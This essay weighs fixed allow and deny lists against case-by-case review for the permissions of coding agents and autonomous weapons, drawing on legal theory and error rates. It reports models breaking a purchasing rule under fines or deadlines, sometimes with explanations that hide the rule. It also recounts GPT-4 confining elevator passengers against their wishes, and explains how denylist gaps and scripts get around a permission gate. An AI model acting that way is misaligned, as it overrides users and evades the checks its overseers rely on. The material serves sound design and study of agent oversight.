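# Fixed Categories or Case-by-Case Judgment in Permissions for Autonomous Agents

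## What a permission decides, and two ways of deciding it

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions without a person directing each one. Examples include software that edits code or sends messages for a user, and some weapons. The people who decide what an agent may do can set rules in advance for whole kinds of objects or actions, such as that a folder is open, a command is forbidden, or warships of a certain type are targets. Or they can leave each action to be judged in its circumstances when it comes up. Engineers who build AI agents now make this choice every time they ship a product. Lawyers have argued over a version of it for about a century, debating whether the law of war should list lawful targets or define them.

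### From proposal to action

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it. The model only produces text. To do anything else it writes out a tool call, which is a request for a single action such as running a command or sending a message, and the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, illustrate the loop with a cooking assistant. A user asks it to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The model calls a search tool, receives a list of recipes, asks the user to pick one, fetches the ingredient list, checks what is already in the pantry and places an order for the rest. In their notation, the action at step *t* is a sample from the model *f*:

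*aₜ* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

Here *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the record of actions and results so far, and *M*ₜ is whatever the agent remembers from earlier sessions. The next action therefore depends on everything the model has read, which may include a web page that a stranger wrote. Because the model samples each action, the same request can also lead to different steps on a second run. Both are reasons to put a check outside the model.

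The permission gate is the check between a proposed tool call and its execution. It can allow the call, block it, or refer it to someone who decides. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, allow rules let a call run, deny rules block it, and ask rules prompt the user. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. The software, not the model, enforces these rules. Written instructions to the model may change what it attempts, but they don't change what the gate allows.

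A block does not usually end the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version of Claude Code in which a second model supervises the agent. When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the human.

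In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report counts from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a closed-off area of the computer and ran without review. The other 720 needed permission to leave it. A reviewing model approved 713 of those and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found another way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In this example, the closed-off area did more than the reviewer to keep the agent in bounds. OpenAI offers the figures as an illustration, and the ratios vary with the use and the configuration.

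### Permission and containment

Engineers call that area a sandbox, an enclosure that the operating system enforces around a running program. A sandbox is a form of containment, not permission. A permission decides whether the agent may attempt an action, while containment limits what the resulting process can reach, whatever anybody approved. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes them as separate settings for Codex, with a "sandbox mode" for what the agent can technically do and an "approval policy" for when it must stop and ask. A lecturer at UT Austin phrases the distinction as two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?"

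By default, Codex on a user's own machine can write only in the current working folder and has no network access. Claude Code's sandbox works similarly, and according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, its limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts. If a user writes a rule that denies the agent access to a file of passwords, the rule blocks the agent's file-reading tool and the common shell commands that name the file. As Anthropic warns, it does not block a Python script that opens the file itself, because the gate examines the command that launches the script and not everything the script then does. A sandbox that blocks access to the file also stops the script from opening it.

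But a sandbox doesn't distinguish between purposes, so once it lets programs connect to a website, they can connect for good reasons or bad ones. It is also inconvenient to use. Anthropic found that each new capability needs its own configuration, and that any task requiring the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Containment therefore leaves fewer actions to decide about, but they tend to be the harder ones. A sandbox also sets a fixed boundary around certain folders and network addresses, so it closely resembles deciding by fixed categories.

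### Categories and judgments

A category permission is fixed in advance for a kind of object or action and applies whatever the circumstances. In software, it is usually a list. An allowlist contains what may always run, a denylist contains what may never run, and an ask-list contains what goes to a judge.

A permission rule can apply to an object, an action or the text of a command. Objects include folders, databases and web domains. As an example of a rule based on action, Claude Code has a built-in allowlist of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. A permission for a database, without further limits, covers both reading a record and deleting it, while a prohibition on deleting covers both scratch files and customer accounts. Many rules therefore combine an object with an action, for instance by allowing the agent to read a folder but not edit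 anything in it. A rule based on text, such as "git push *", matches any command beginning with those words, so it covers an operation only if the agent writes the command in the expected way.

Contextual judgment is a decision about one action in light of its purpose, target, timing and likely effects. The judge may be the user responding to a prompt, a second model that reviews the agent's proposed actions, or the agent itself. Only the agent's own judgment remains when a user switches off both the prompts and the sandbox. OpenAI trains its models to respect its policies even then, but nothing in the computer's environment enforces them. Trębacz and colleagues give a reason not to leave the decision to the working agent: training optimises it to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A separate reviewer has a narrower job, and its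 developers can test it independently.

Siu and colleagues try to specify what a judge would have to know. Their "execution context" contains the user's prompt, the record of the task so far, the agent's memory, the state of the outside systems, the sources whose identity the system has confirmed, and a map of who may access what. They then compare two runs in which an agent encounters the same instruction to delete a file identified by number. In one, the deletion is part of a clean-up the user wanted, and in the other it destroys data on behalf of an attacker. They conclude that security is a relation between an action and its context, not a property of the action alone.

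If this is correct, no rule that looks only at the action can get both runs right, however carefully someone writes it. That limits category permissions, but it does not follow that a judge will do better. The same framework relies on "oracle functions", which would reveal which input caused an action and where that input came from, and the paper does not claim that anyone can build these perfectly. An actual judge, human or model, sees only part of the context and has to guess the rest.

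Working systems generally use both fixed categories and case-by-case judgment, but they switch between them at different points. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fixed allowlist approves harmless tools, a second fixed rule approves edits inside the project folder, and only the remaining actions go to a model. Codex switches at the edge of the sandbox.

### A push and a truck

Programmers keep their code in repositories, shared stores that record every change, and they "push" when they upload new work to one. A team's own repository is normally private, but anyone can read a public one. Programmers push code to their team's private repository several times a day, but pushing the same code to a public repository may give away the company's product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses this example to explain why its reviewing model now checks whether the destination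 is public, private or trusted before a push runs. The command can look the same in each case, since "git push" on its own sends the work to whatever destination somebody configured earlier.

The other example comes from the law of war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses the case of a civilian vehicle. An ordinary truck is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it. If an army requisitions the truck to carry soldiers to the front, it can become a military objective, which the other side may lawfully attack, provided it meets a two-part legal test. It can keep that status only while the army uses it that way. Meanwhile, similar trucks on the same road may be carrying civilians fleeing the fighting. Buildings can change status too. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 4*, on the treatment of objects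 in armed conflict, mentions a school or a hotel that enemy troops use as a barracks.

In both examples, the right answer changes even though the kind of action or object stays the same, but the push is easier to judge than the truck. The answer for a push depends on its destination, which a computer can look up. A team could write a category permission for pushes to its own private repositories and get most cases right, at least until someone makes one of those repositories public. Judging the truck requires someone to observe how it is being used, which the enemy may be trying to conceal.

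A coding tool can fairly be compared to an autonomous weapon because in both cases a person gives permission before the specific actions are known. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. It need not use AI, and a landmine meets the definition. The user does not choose the particular target and will probably not know what it is, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. Activating the weapon therefore permits a class of strikes, much as a developer's allow rule permits commands that nobody has yet seen. The ICRC concludes that commanders, when activating the weapon, must assess the lawfulness of every strike it might make across the whole area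 and period of its operation, including under foreseeable changes in conditions. It considers this possible only under tight limits on the targets and the surroundings.

The parallel between software permissions and autonomous weapons is imperfect. A software gate can pause and refer a doubtful case to someone, whereas an autonomous weapon can strike without a referral. According to the ICRC, human operators currently supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene, though mines have a much worse history. A strike is also irreversible, while a programmer can often restore deleted code from a copy. The ICRC maintains that humans must make the legal judgment about an attack, but software companies already let a model make the equivalent decision about a command. Both fields still face the difficulty of deciding in advance about cases that will arise later.

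### Two ways of being wrong

A gate makes an error when it lets a harmful action through or stops a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Statisticians call these errors false negatives and false positives.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 pushes in a month. Of these, 190 go to the team's private repository and are harmless, and 10 would put private code in public. A gate stops 8 of the harmful pushes and 19 of the harmless ones, so its miss rate is 20% (2 of 10) and its false-block rate is 10% (19 of 190). A rule that allows every push would lower the false-block rate to zero but raise the miss rate to 100%. It would still be right in 190 of 200 cases, so a single accuracy score would make it look excellent even though it stops nothing. This is why the two rates need separate denominators.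 A rule that forbids every push would miss nothing but have a false-block rate of 100%. A rule based only on whether the action is a push can reduce one error rate only by increasing the other. To reduce both, it must also take the destination into account.

A model that judges actions case by case also has to trade wrongly blocked actions against missed ones. When Anthropic tested the reviewing model in auto mode, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, or about 40. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, or about nine. A quick first stage, tuned for caution and used alone, missed only 6.6% of those actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding a slower second stage removed nearly all the false blocks but let more of the unauthorised actions through. With only 52 such actions in the test, one more or one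 fewer miss would change the miss rate by about two percentage points.

Which error matters more depends on the consequences. For a weapon, a miss means permitting a strike on a truck full of civilians, and a false block means letting a troop carrier get away. For a coding agent, a false block typically means one retry. But if the gate keeps referring harmless actions to the user, people look for a way around it. Trębacz and colleagues found that some frustrated Codex users turned the restrictions off altogether, and that a sizable minority within OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything.

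## The general argument over fixed rules and case-by-case standards

Lawyers usually call the two approaches rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles most of what is allowed before anybody drives. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a police officer or a court to decide what was unreasonable on that road in that weather. Category permissions are rules, and contextual judgment means applying a standard.

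### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. An automobile is plainly a vehicle, but Hart asked whether the rule also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. He argued that a general word must have standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate. A "penumbra of debatable cases" surrounds this core of settled meaning, and these cases share some features with the standard instance but lack others. Hart later called this the open texture of general words.

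Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because the dispute is about whether the rule covers the case. Someone has to decide, and Hart thought a sound decision depends on some idea of what the law ought to be. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to delete files. Removing a file is in the core. Emptying the file but keeping its name, or moving it to a folder that the system clears every night, is in the penumbra. If a gate works by matching the text of commands, the programmer has already decided such cases, perhaps without noticing, by choosing which commands to list.

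Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who replied to Hart the same year, read him as saying that interpretation commonly means finding what individual words refer to. Fuller's counterexample was a military truck in perfect working order that some citizens want to place in the park as a war memorial. As the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008) points out, the truck would count as a vehicle in ordinary talk, so Fuller was attacking the core and not the penumbra. Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule covered the truck without asking what the rule was for.

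If Hart is right, the designer of a permission gate can write rules for the clear cases and refer the rest to a judge, but on Fuller's view even the clear cases need someone to consider the rule's purpose. However, cases like the memorial are rare, and a designer may accept getting a few of them wrong if the mistakes do little harm.

### Rules that apply even when their reasons do not

Schauer (1991), in *Playing by the Rules*, accepts that rules sometimes give the wrong result and defends them anyway. He treats a rule as a generalisation that fits its purpose imperfectly. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose does require. In a review of the book, Judith Wagner DeCew repeats two of his examples. Driving above 55 miles per hour is not always hazardous, so a speed limit of 55 is over-inclusive.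 A minimum drinking age of 21 is both under-inclusive, since some people over 21 cannot drink responsibly, and over-inclusive, since some 20-year-olds can.

In Schauer's view, these mismatches do not make a rule defective. When a counterexample turns up, people must decide whether to follow the rule anyway, and it counts as a rule because they often do. A person who follows a rule only when it gives the best result is deciding case by case. Following a rule therefore means sometimes accepting a worse result than a perfect judge would have reached. That can still be sensible, because actual judges are not perfect. Schauer describes rules as devices for allocating power among decision-makers, and a strict rule moves the decision from whoever is on the spot to whoever wrote the rule.

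Larry Alexander argues in *The deceptive nature of rules* that rules work best when people believe something about them that is not quite true. The writer of a rule wants people to obey it every time, because the exceptions they grant themselves will too often be mistakes. But someone who can see that the present case really is an exception has little reason to obey. A mechanical gate avoids this problem because it applies the rule without judging whether the case is an exception.

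### Writing costs and application costs

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use, both for people trying to find out what they may do and for the court that later judges what they did. A rule is therefore worth writing if a question comes up often, but if it comes up rarely, it is cheaper to wait for the case and decide it then.

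Let *F*ᵣ and *F*ₛ be the costs of writing a rule and a standard, and *a*ᵣ and *a*ₛ the costs of applying each of them once. Over *N* cases, the rule is cheaper when

*N* × (*a*ₛ − *a*ᵣ) > *F*ᵣ − *F*ₛ

Suppose a team needs 40 hours to write and test a detailed rule about deleting files, but only 4 hours to write general guidance for a human reviewer. Applying the rule then takes no staff time, while the reviewer spends one minute on each deletion. The rule takes 36 hours, or 2,160 minutes, longer to prepare, so it saves time overall once the agent has proposed more than 2,160 deletions.

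Kaplow also separates two questions that people tend to confuse: whether the law gets its content before or after people act, and how detailed that content is. A rule can be very detailed, and a judge can apply a standard crudely, so someone who complains that rules are over-inclusive may really be comparing a simple rule with a careful judge. A rule that checks the destination of an upload is more detailed than one that covers all uploads, but it is still a rule.

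### The case for rules

Fixed rules are predictable. A user who leaves an agent working overnight can read the list of permitted commands and know which steps will run. But rules written in ordinary words are less predictable in what Hart called the penumbra, the borderline cases where it is unclear whether a word applies. Changing circumstances also limit the predictability of every rule. According to *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), rules are reliable, low-effort guides only while certain important facts about the world stay constant. For example, a rule that allows uploads to a private repository still allows them after someone makes the repository public. The user can predict that the upload will be allowed but may not foresee that it will expose the files.

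Rules are also easy to apply, as Kaplow argues. However, the formula above counts only the effort of deciding and omits the harm from wrong decisions. A rule that stops some harmless actions will stop them every time they come up, so the high frequency that made the rule worth writing also multiplies its errors.

A third argument is that rules resist pressure and self-serving reasoning. Someone who decides case by case can give in to pleading or find reasons for the convenient answer. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tests whether a written rule protects a language model from this. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants in a simulated company, under an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest vendor with the required certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the regulation as a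 command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with Gneezy and Rustichini's finding that fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare led to more late pickups, because parents treated the fine as a price.

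Deadlines had an even larger effect. When the fine was small, the regulation was neutrally worded and the user pleaded urgency, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked brought only Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%. The neutral wording explains part of this, since it mentioned the regulation without telling the models to follow it, and each rate comes from at most 25 trials. But Gemini's drop to 34% happened under a direct command. A written rule gives little protection unless something outside the agent enforces it.

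Finally, rules are easy to audit. An auditor can rerun the rule on a log of past actions to check that the gate applied it correctly. But this shows only that the gate followed the rule. If the rule allows "git push", the auditor would approve every upload in the log, including any that published the company's code. To find those, the auditor has to consider what the rule was for, which takes the same judgment the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

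### The case for judgment

Hart observed that people keep inventing things that the writers of a rule did not foresee. A judge can consider a new case on its merits, whereas a list has no entry for it. But judges have the least experience with new cases, and a rule can require that anything not on the list be refused or referred for review. This is crude, but its mistakes are mostly false blocks, which for a coding agent usually do less harm than wrongly allowed actions.

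A judge can also follow a rule's purpose when its wording would lead to a different result, as Fuller wanted for the memorial truck. But a rule may have several purposes. The ban on vehicles might be meant to protect quiet, clean air or children's safety. An electric car is quiet and clean, but it can still endanger children. Judges then have to decide which purpose matters most, and they may disagree.

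Case-by-case judgment can produce absurd results as well as prevent them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that the absurdity doctrine lets American courts disregard or modify a provision if applying it would lead to a result that no reasonable person could endorse. The paper also describes a conversation in which the researchers asked GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. An earlier passenger had said that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It later let them out, on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good. This is a single conversation with an old model, but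 a fixed rule to open the doors at the requested floor would have done better.

### When judging becomes cheap

When Kaplow wrote, applying a standard took a person's time. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that lawmakers would no longer need to choose between rules and standards once machines could make predictions easily. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, or "micro-directives", covering every situation. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues more modestly that standards' disadvantage in certainty shrinks as computers get better at legal search and prediction. A reviewing model at a permission gate comes fairly close to what Casey and Niblett describe, since the agent proposes an action and immediately receives a decision on whether it may proceed.

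If a model replaces the human reviewer in the deletion example and each review costs as much as one second of a person's time, the rule becomes cheaper than review only after 129,600 deletions instead of 2,160. But agents also act far more often than people do. A company whose agents proposed 10,000 deletions a day would reach the new threshold in 13 days. Kaplow's cost argument therefore weakens much more for unusual actions than for routine ones. A rule that needs frequent rewriting may never become cheaper than review, because each revision adds to the cost of writing it.

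The argument that rules are more predictable applies only partly to agents. The agent no longer has to guess how a court will rule after the fact, but the user still doesn't know in advance which steps a model will approve. He and colleagues asked five model judges whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 principles adapted from those Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the principles, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Telling all five to interpret the principles the same way, for example narrowly, generally reduced the disagreement, though the effect varied by principle.

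Other experiments found model judges to be very consistent. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. In one of his experiments, judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a case. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the models were completely consistent and made none. These results probably differ from those of He and colleagues because of the text the models had to apply. Posner's models had legal rules, whereas one of the principles that He and colleagues used was that a response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". If so, a model judge is predictable to the extent that someone has already written something like a rule for it, which brings back some of the work of writing rules that the judge was meant to avoid.

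Posner's results also complicate the argument about pressure. In a war crimes case, how sympathetic the defendant was had some influence on the human judges but none on the models. This seems to conflict with the results for the purchasing assistants, which gave way to a deadline, but those assistants had to complete a purchase and had instructions to keep costs down, while Posner's models only had to judge. The difference supports using a separate reviewer, although what the reviewer reads can still mislead it.

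Rules are easier to audit than case-by-case decisions, and this is the advantage that quick judgment by models does least to replace. Posner warns that a model can produce plausible legal arguments that are not the reasons for its decision. Okamoto and colleagues found that the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of 6,743 violations, so an auditor reading their explanations would have found most of them. In the other 4%, the explanations gave no sign that a rule existed. The share of violations with no such sign was highest for Mistral Small, at 7.4%, although it was among the most compliant models, so a team cannot assume that a compliant model is also easy to audit.

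A similar concern applies to law in general. *The Death of Law?* (Endicott and Yeung, 2021) uses the ideal of the rule of law to assess proposals to replace general laws with norms computed for each individual. Even if a machine decides accurately for each person at the moment of action, people can't read its decision in advance and object to it, as they can with a general rule.

### A break-even calculation

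If running costs are equal, the choice between a fixed rule and a case-by-case judge depends on their errors. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A hypothetical strict rule that misses 5% of the harmful actions and blocks 5% of the harmless ones would average 0.5 misses and 49.5 false blocks. A judge with the error rates Anthropic measured for its reviewing model, 17% for misses and 0.4% for false blocks, would average 1.7 misses and about 4 false blocks. The rule avoids 1.2 misses but adds about 45.5 false blocks, so it is better only if one miss does more harm than about 38 false blocks (45.5 ÷ 1.2).

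If a false block wastes one minute of someone's time, the rule is better when a miss does more than 38 minutes of damage, as publishing a company's private code easily would. The judge is better for file deletions that someone can reverse in ten minutes.

More generally, let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful, *m* a gate's miss rate and *b* its false-block rate, with the subscripts r for the rule and j for the judge. The rule wins if the cost of a miss, measured in false blocks, is greater than

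[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [(*b*ᵣ − *b*ⱼ) ÷ (*m*ⱼ − *m*ᵣ)]

With the rates above, the second bracket is 0.046 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.38. The first bracket changes quickly with the share of harmful actions, as the table shows for 1,000 actions.

| Share harmful | Rule: misses / false blocks | Judge: misses / false blocks | Rule wins if one miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 / 50 | 0.17 / 4 | 383 false blocks |
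| 1% | 0.5 / 49.5 | 1.7 / 4 | 38 false blocks |
| 10% | 5 / 45 | 17 / 3.6 | 3.5 false blocks |
| 50% | 25 / 25 | 85 / 2 | 0.4 false blocks |

When at least about 28% of actions are harmful, the strict rule is better even if a miss does no more damage than a false block. When harmful actions are very rare, nearly everything the rule stops is harmless, so the judge is better unless a miss would be very damaging.

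These thresholds are rough. Because Anthropic's test included few harmful actions, a 95% confidence interval around its miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. If 1% of actions are harmful, that range alone would put the break-even point anywhere from about 18 false blocks to more than 100. The strict rule's rates are invented, and if it missed as many harmful actions as the judge, it would never be worth its extra false blocks. Including the judge's running costs would lower the threshold, from 38 to about 30 if each review counted as one hundredth of a false block. A team could also run both gates in series, which would change the error rates.

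The share of harmful actions is the hardest of these numbers to know, and it varies between kinds of action. An agent that reads only its user's own files may almost never propose harmful actions, while one that reads strangers' web pages could propose them much more often, especially if someone is trying to manipulate it. A team choosing between the same rule and the same judge could reasonably use the judge for the first agent and the rule for the second.

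## Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

A coding agent does much of its work through shell commands, lines of text that tell the operating system to run a program. Before a command runs, the permission gate compares its text with patterns that the user or the developer wrote. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as three lists: a denylist, an allowlist and an ask-list for every command the other two don't cover.

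### The order of checking

Products check the lists in different orders, which can change the outcome. Suppose a user allows every command that begins with "git", the program that manages code repositories, but wants a prompt for every command that begins with "git push". A push matches both rules. Claude Code prompts the user because it checks ask rules before allow rules. Codex also prompts, since under OpenAI's *Rules* the strictest matching decision wins. Docker's agent checks allow rules before ask rules, so it runs the push without a prompt. Docker's *Permissions* advises users who want a prompt to narrow the allow rule. OpenCode, another coding agent, applies the last rule that matches, so OpenCode's *Permissions* says a specific exception should come after the broad rule. If the user puts the "git push" rule first, the push runs without a prompt.

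In most of these products, prohibitions override permissions. In GitHub's command-line agent, a deny rule holds even when the user has turned on an option that allows all tools. A company can therefore forbid a command once and no allow rule will restore it, but nobody can make an exception either. In Anthropic's example, a ban on all commands for managing Amazon's cloud services also blocks the one that lists stored files. OpenCode's rule order permits such exceptions, but a broad allow rule added at the end can accidentally cancel an earlier prohibition. For prohibitions that must hold, OpenCode has a separate layer of policies that can only deny.

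### Matching patterns

In Claude Code's rules, an asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any text, so its position determines how much a rule covers. "git log *" covers only commands that show the history, while "git *" covers everything git can do, including deleting branches. "ls *", with a space, covers the program that lists files, but "ls*" also covers any other program whose name starts with "ls". Codex avoids this problem by comparing whole words instead of characters.

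One line of text can also contain several commands. Claude Code splits such a line and runs it without a prompt only if every part qualifies, while a single forbidden part blocks the whole line. Codex splits simple chains of commands too. If a script is too complicated to split reliably, Codex treats it as one command, so permission for one part doesn't extend to the rest.

### Commands that match nothing

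An agent will eventually write a command that matches nothing on the lists, however long they are. Anthropic and Docker both let the user choose what happens in that case.

| What the gate does with an unmatched command | Claude Code's mode | Docker's mode |
|---|---|---|
| Refers it to a judge | Manual (the user) or auto (a model) | Strict or balanced (the user) |
| Refuses it | dontAsk | Restricted |
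| Runs it | bypassPermissions | Autonomous |

In most of these modes, the software first lets through commands it recognises as harmless, such as listing files. Docker's strict mode prompts for approval even for those.

If the gate refuses commands it doesn't recognise, safety depends on the allowlist, but if it runs them, only the denylist offers any protection. The stated default can be misleading. OpenCode asks about a call that matches no rule, but every OpenCode agent starts with a rule allowing every action on every resource, followed by a few exceptions for files that often contain passwords. The agent therefore rarely asks until the user adds rules.

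### Fail-safe defaults and least privilege

The argument about defaults is older than coding agents. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for designing systems that protect stored information. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system should start with no access and specify the conditions for granting it. They credited E. Glaser with suggesting this in 1965. Under another, least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job, mainly to limit damage from accidents and errors.

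Saltzer and Schroeder based the first principle on the mistakes designers make. In a large system, nobody considers every object carefully. If the system grants access only by explicit permission, an oversight usually leads to a refusal, and someone who needed the access soon complains. If the system grants access unless a rule forbids it, an oversight allows access that should have been refused, and in normal use nobody may notice.

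Overlooked commands cause opposite errors under a denylist and an allowlist, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agent could write 1,000 different commands, of which 50 are harmful. The person writing the list has considered only 300 of them, and has correctly identified 20 as harmful and 280 as harmless. A denylist of the 20 lets everything else run, so it misses 30 of the 50 harmful commands, or 60%, and blocks nothing harmless. An allowlist of the 280 refuses everything else, so it misses nothing harmful but blocks 670 of the 950 harmless commands, or about 71%. In practice the allowlist would block a smaller share of what the agent does, because the list's writer is more likely to have considered the commands that agents use often.

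*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how blocking too much can hinder agents. Twelve coding agents attempted 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy that limited the network to approved addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under the policy, the share of tasks completed fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. For seven of the tasks, no solution complied with the policy. The operating system enforced these limits, so the figures do not measure command lists directly, but the limits, like a list of allowed commands, block whatever nobody has approved.

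The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that refusals become apparent quickly. When the restrictions caused an agent to fail, it seldom stopped early and more often ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. An agent that can't open a file may spend an hour trying other approaches, where a person would ask for access. However, Davidovich and colleagues did not tell the agents about the restrictions, and a gate that returns a clear refusal with a reason might reduce wasted effort.

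Fail-safe defaults don't limit how much an allowlist permits, but least privilege does. A gate can refuse every unlisted command and still offer little protection if the list includes an entry as broad as "python *".

### Text and effect

So far the example has assumed that each command is either harmful or harmless. Chen and Lin's definitions show why this is too simple. They define a deny rule as a yes-or-no test on a command and its arguments, the words that follow the program's name:

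*r*(*c*, *a*) ∈ {true, false}

Here *c* is the program and *a* is the list of arguments. They define an operation, by contrast, as a change in the state of the system:

*o* : *S* → *S*

*S* is the set of all possible states of, for example, the file system, and *o* maps the state before the command to the state after it. The rule checks the command's text, but the harm comes from the change of state, and texts do not correspond one to one with changes of state.

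An operating system comes with many programs whose functions overlap, so there are usually several ways to read, copy or alter a file. This is a serious weakness for a denylist, which blocks only the commands its writer thought of. Chen and Lin tested 1,709 real denylists and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% failed to fully block what they were meant to block, and that completing a list aimed at specific operations would take 217 more commands on average. An allowlist has less trouble, because a harmless operation written in an unfamiliar way is just refused or triggers a prompt.

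The same command can also have different effects depending on the state of the system when it runs. A command to delete a folder called "build" does nothing on a computer without one. On most programmers' computers, it removes temporary files that a program can recreate in a minute. If a colleague has stored the only copy of a report there, it destroys the report. As with the push to a public or private repository, a rule that tests only the command's text will be wrong in at least one of these cases. This problem affects both allowlists and denylists, and it is worst for programs with many uses.

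An author can reduce the first of these two weaknesses by adding entries to the list, though it may take hundreds. Adding entries cannot remove the second, because the command does not contain the information that separates the harmless case from the harmful one.

### The rules that users write

Many users write very broad rules. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. It also reported that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever code the agent gives it.

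Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had made a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote an allow rule wrote one that permits nearly everything. If they are shares of those who had made a rule, about half did, or roughly a quarter of all users. Broad rules are common in either case. Anthropic also found that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, so people were not tightening their lists as they gained experience.

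### Faulty lists or poor upkeep

A defender of lists could blame these results on the work of maintaining them. A narrow list needs an entry for each command the agent uses, and every missing entry interrupts the user. A single rule allowing Python ends most of these interruptions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, note that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them, a pattern already found in older permission systems.

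The software can make the problem worse by turning a passing decision into a lasting rule, which still applies when the agent is working on something else. When a user of OpenCode approves a command with "allow always", the program may save a broader pattern that also covers later commands of the same type. Claude Code offers a similar option, but only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about approval decisions. The answers depended on the task, the risk and the environment, and people examined requests less closely under time pressure. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and that designers should not treat them as a stable preference.

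If upkeep is the problem, better tools should help. Codex lets users attach examples to a rule, showing which commands it should and should not match, and checks the examples when it loads the rule. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to test for least privilege. The software runs a coding task with and without a permission, and reports the permission as suspicious if the agent completes the task both times. This could catch many needlessly broad rules, but it shows only that one task did not need the permission, and another task might need it.

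But maintaining the list better would not solve the interpreter problem. An agent that analyses data may write a new Python script every few minutes, and no text pattern separates the harmless scripts from the harmful ones. With a list, the user can only allow them all, forbid them all or review each one. Allowing them all may be careless, but neither of the other options is good.

Other evidence suggests that lists cannot express most of what people want to forbid. Many developers write instructions for Claude Code in prose files that the model reads. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 of these files and used a model to pick out 870 security rules. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had an equivalent among Claude Code's built-in controls, depending on how closely the control had to match. For example, a ban on running one named command has an exact equivalent, but a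 ban on putting customers' secrets in logs does not, because enforcing it requires recognising a secret. Yan also counted sandbox settings as controls, so lists alone would cover no more than this. However, the figure probably understates how useful lists are, because developers who can express a prohibition as a deny rule may not repeat it in prose, which leaves the harder rules in the files.

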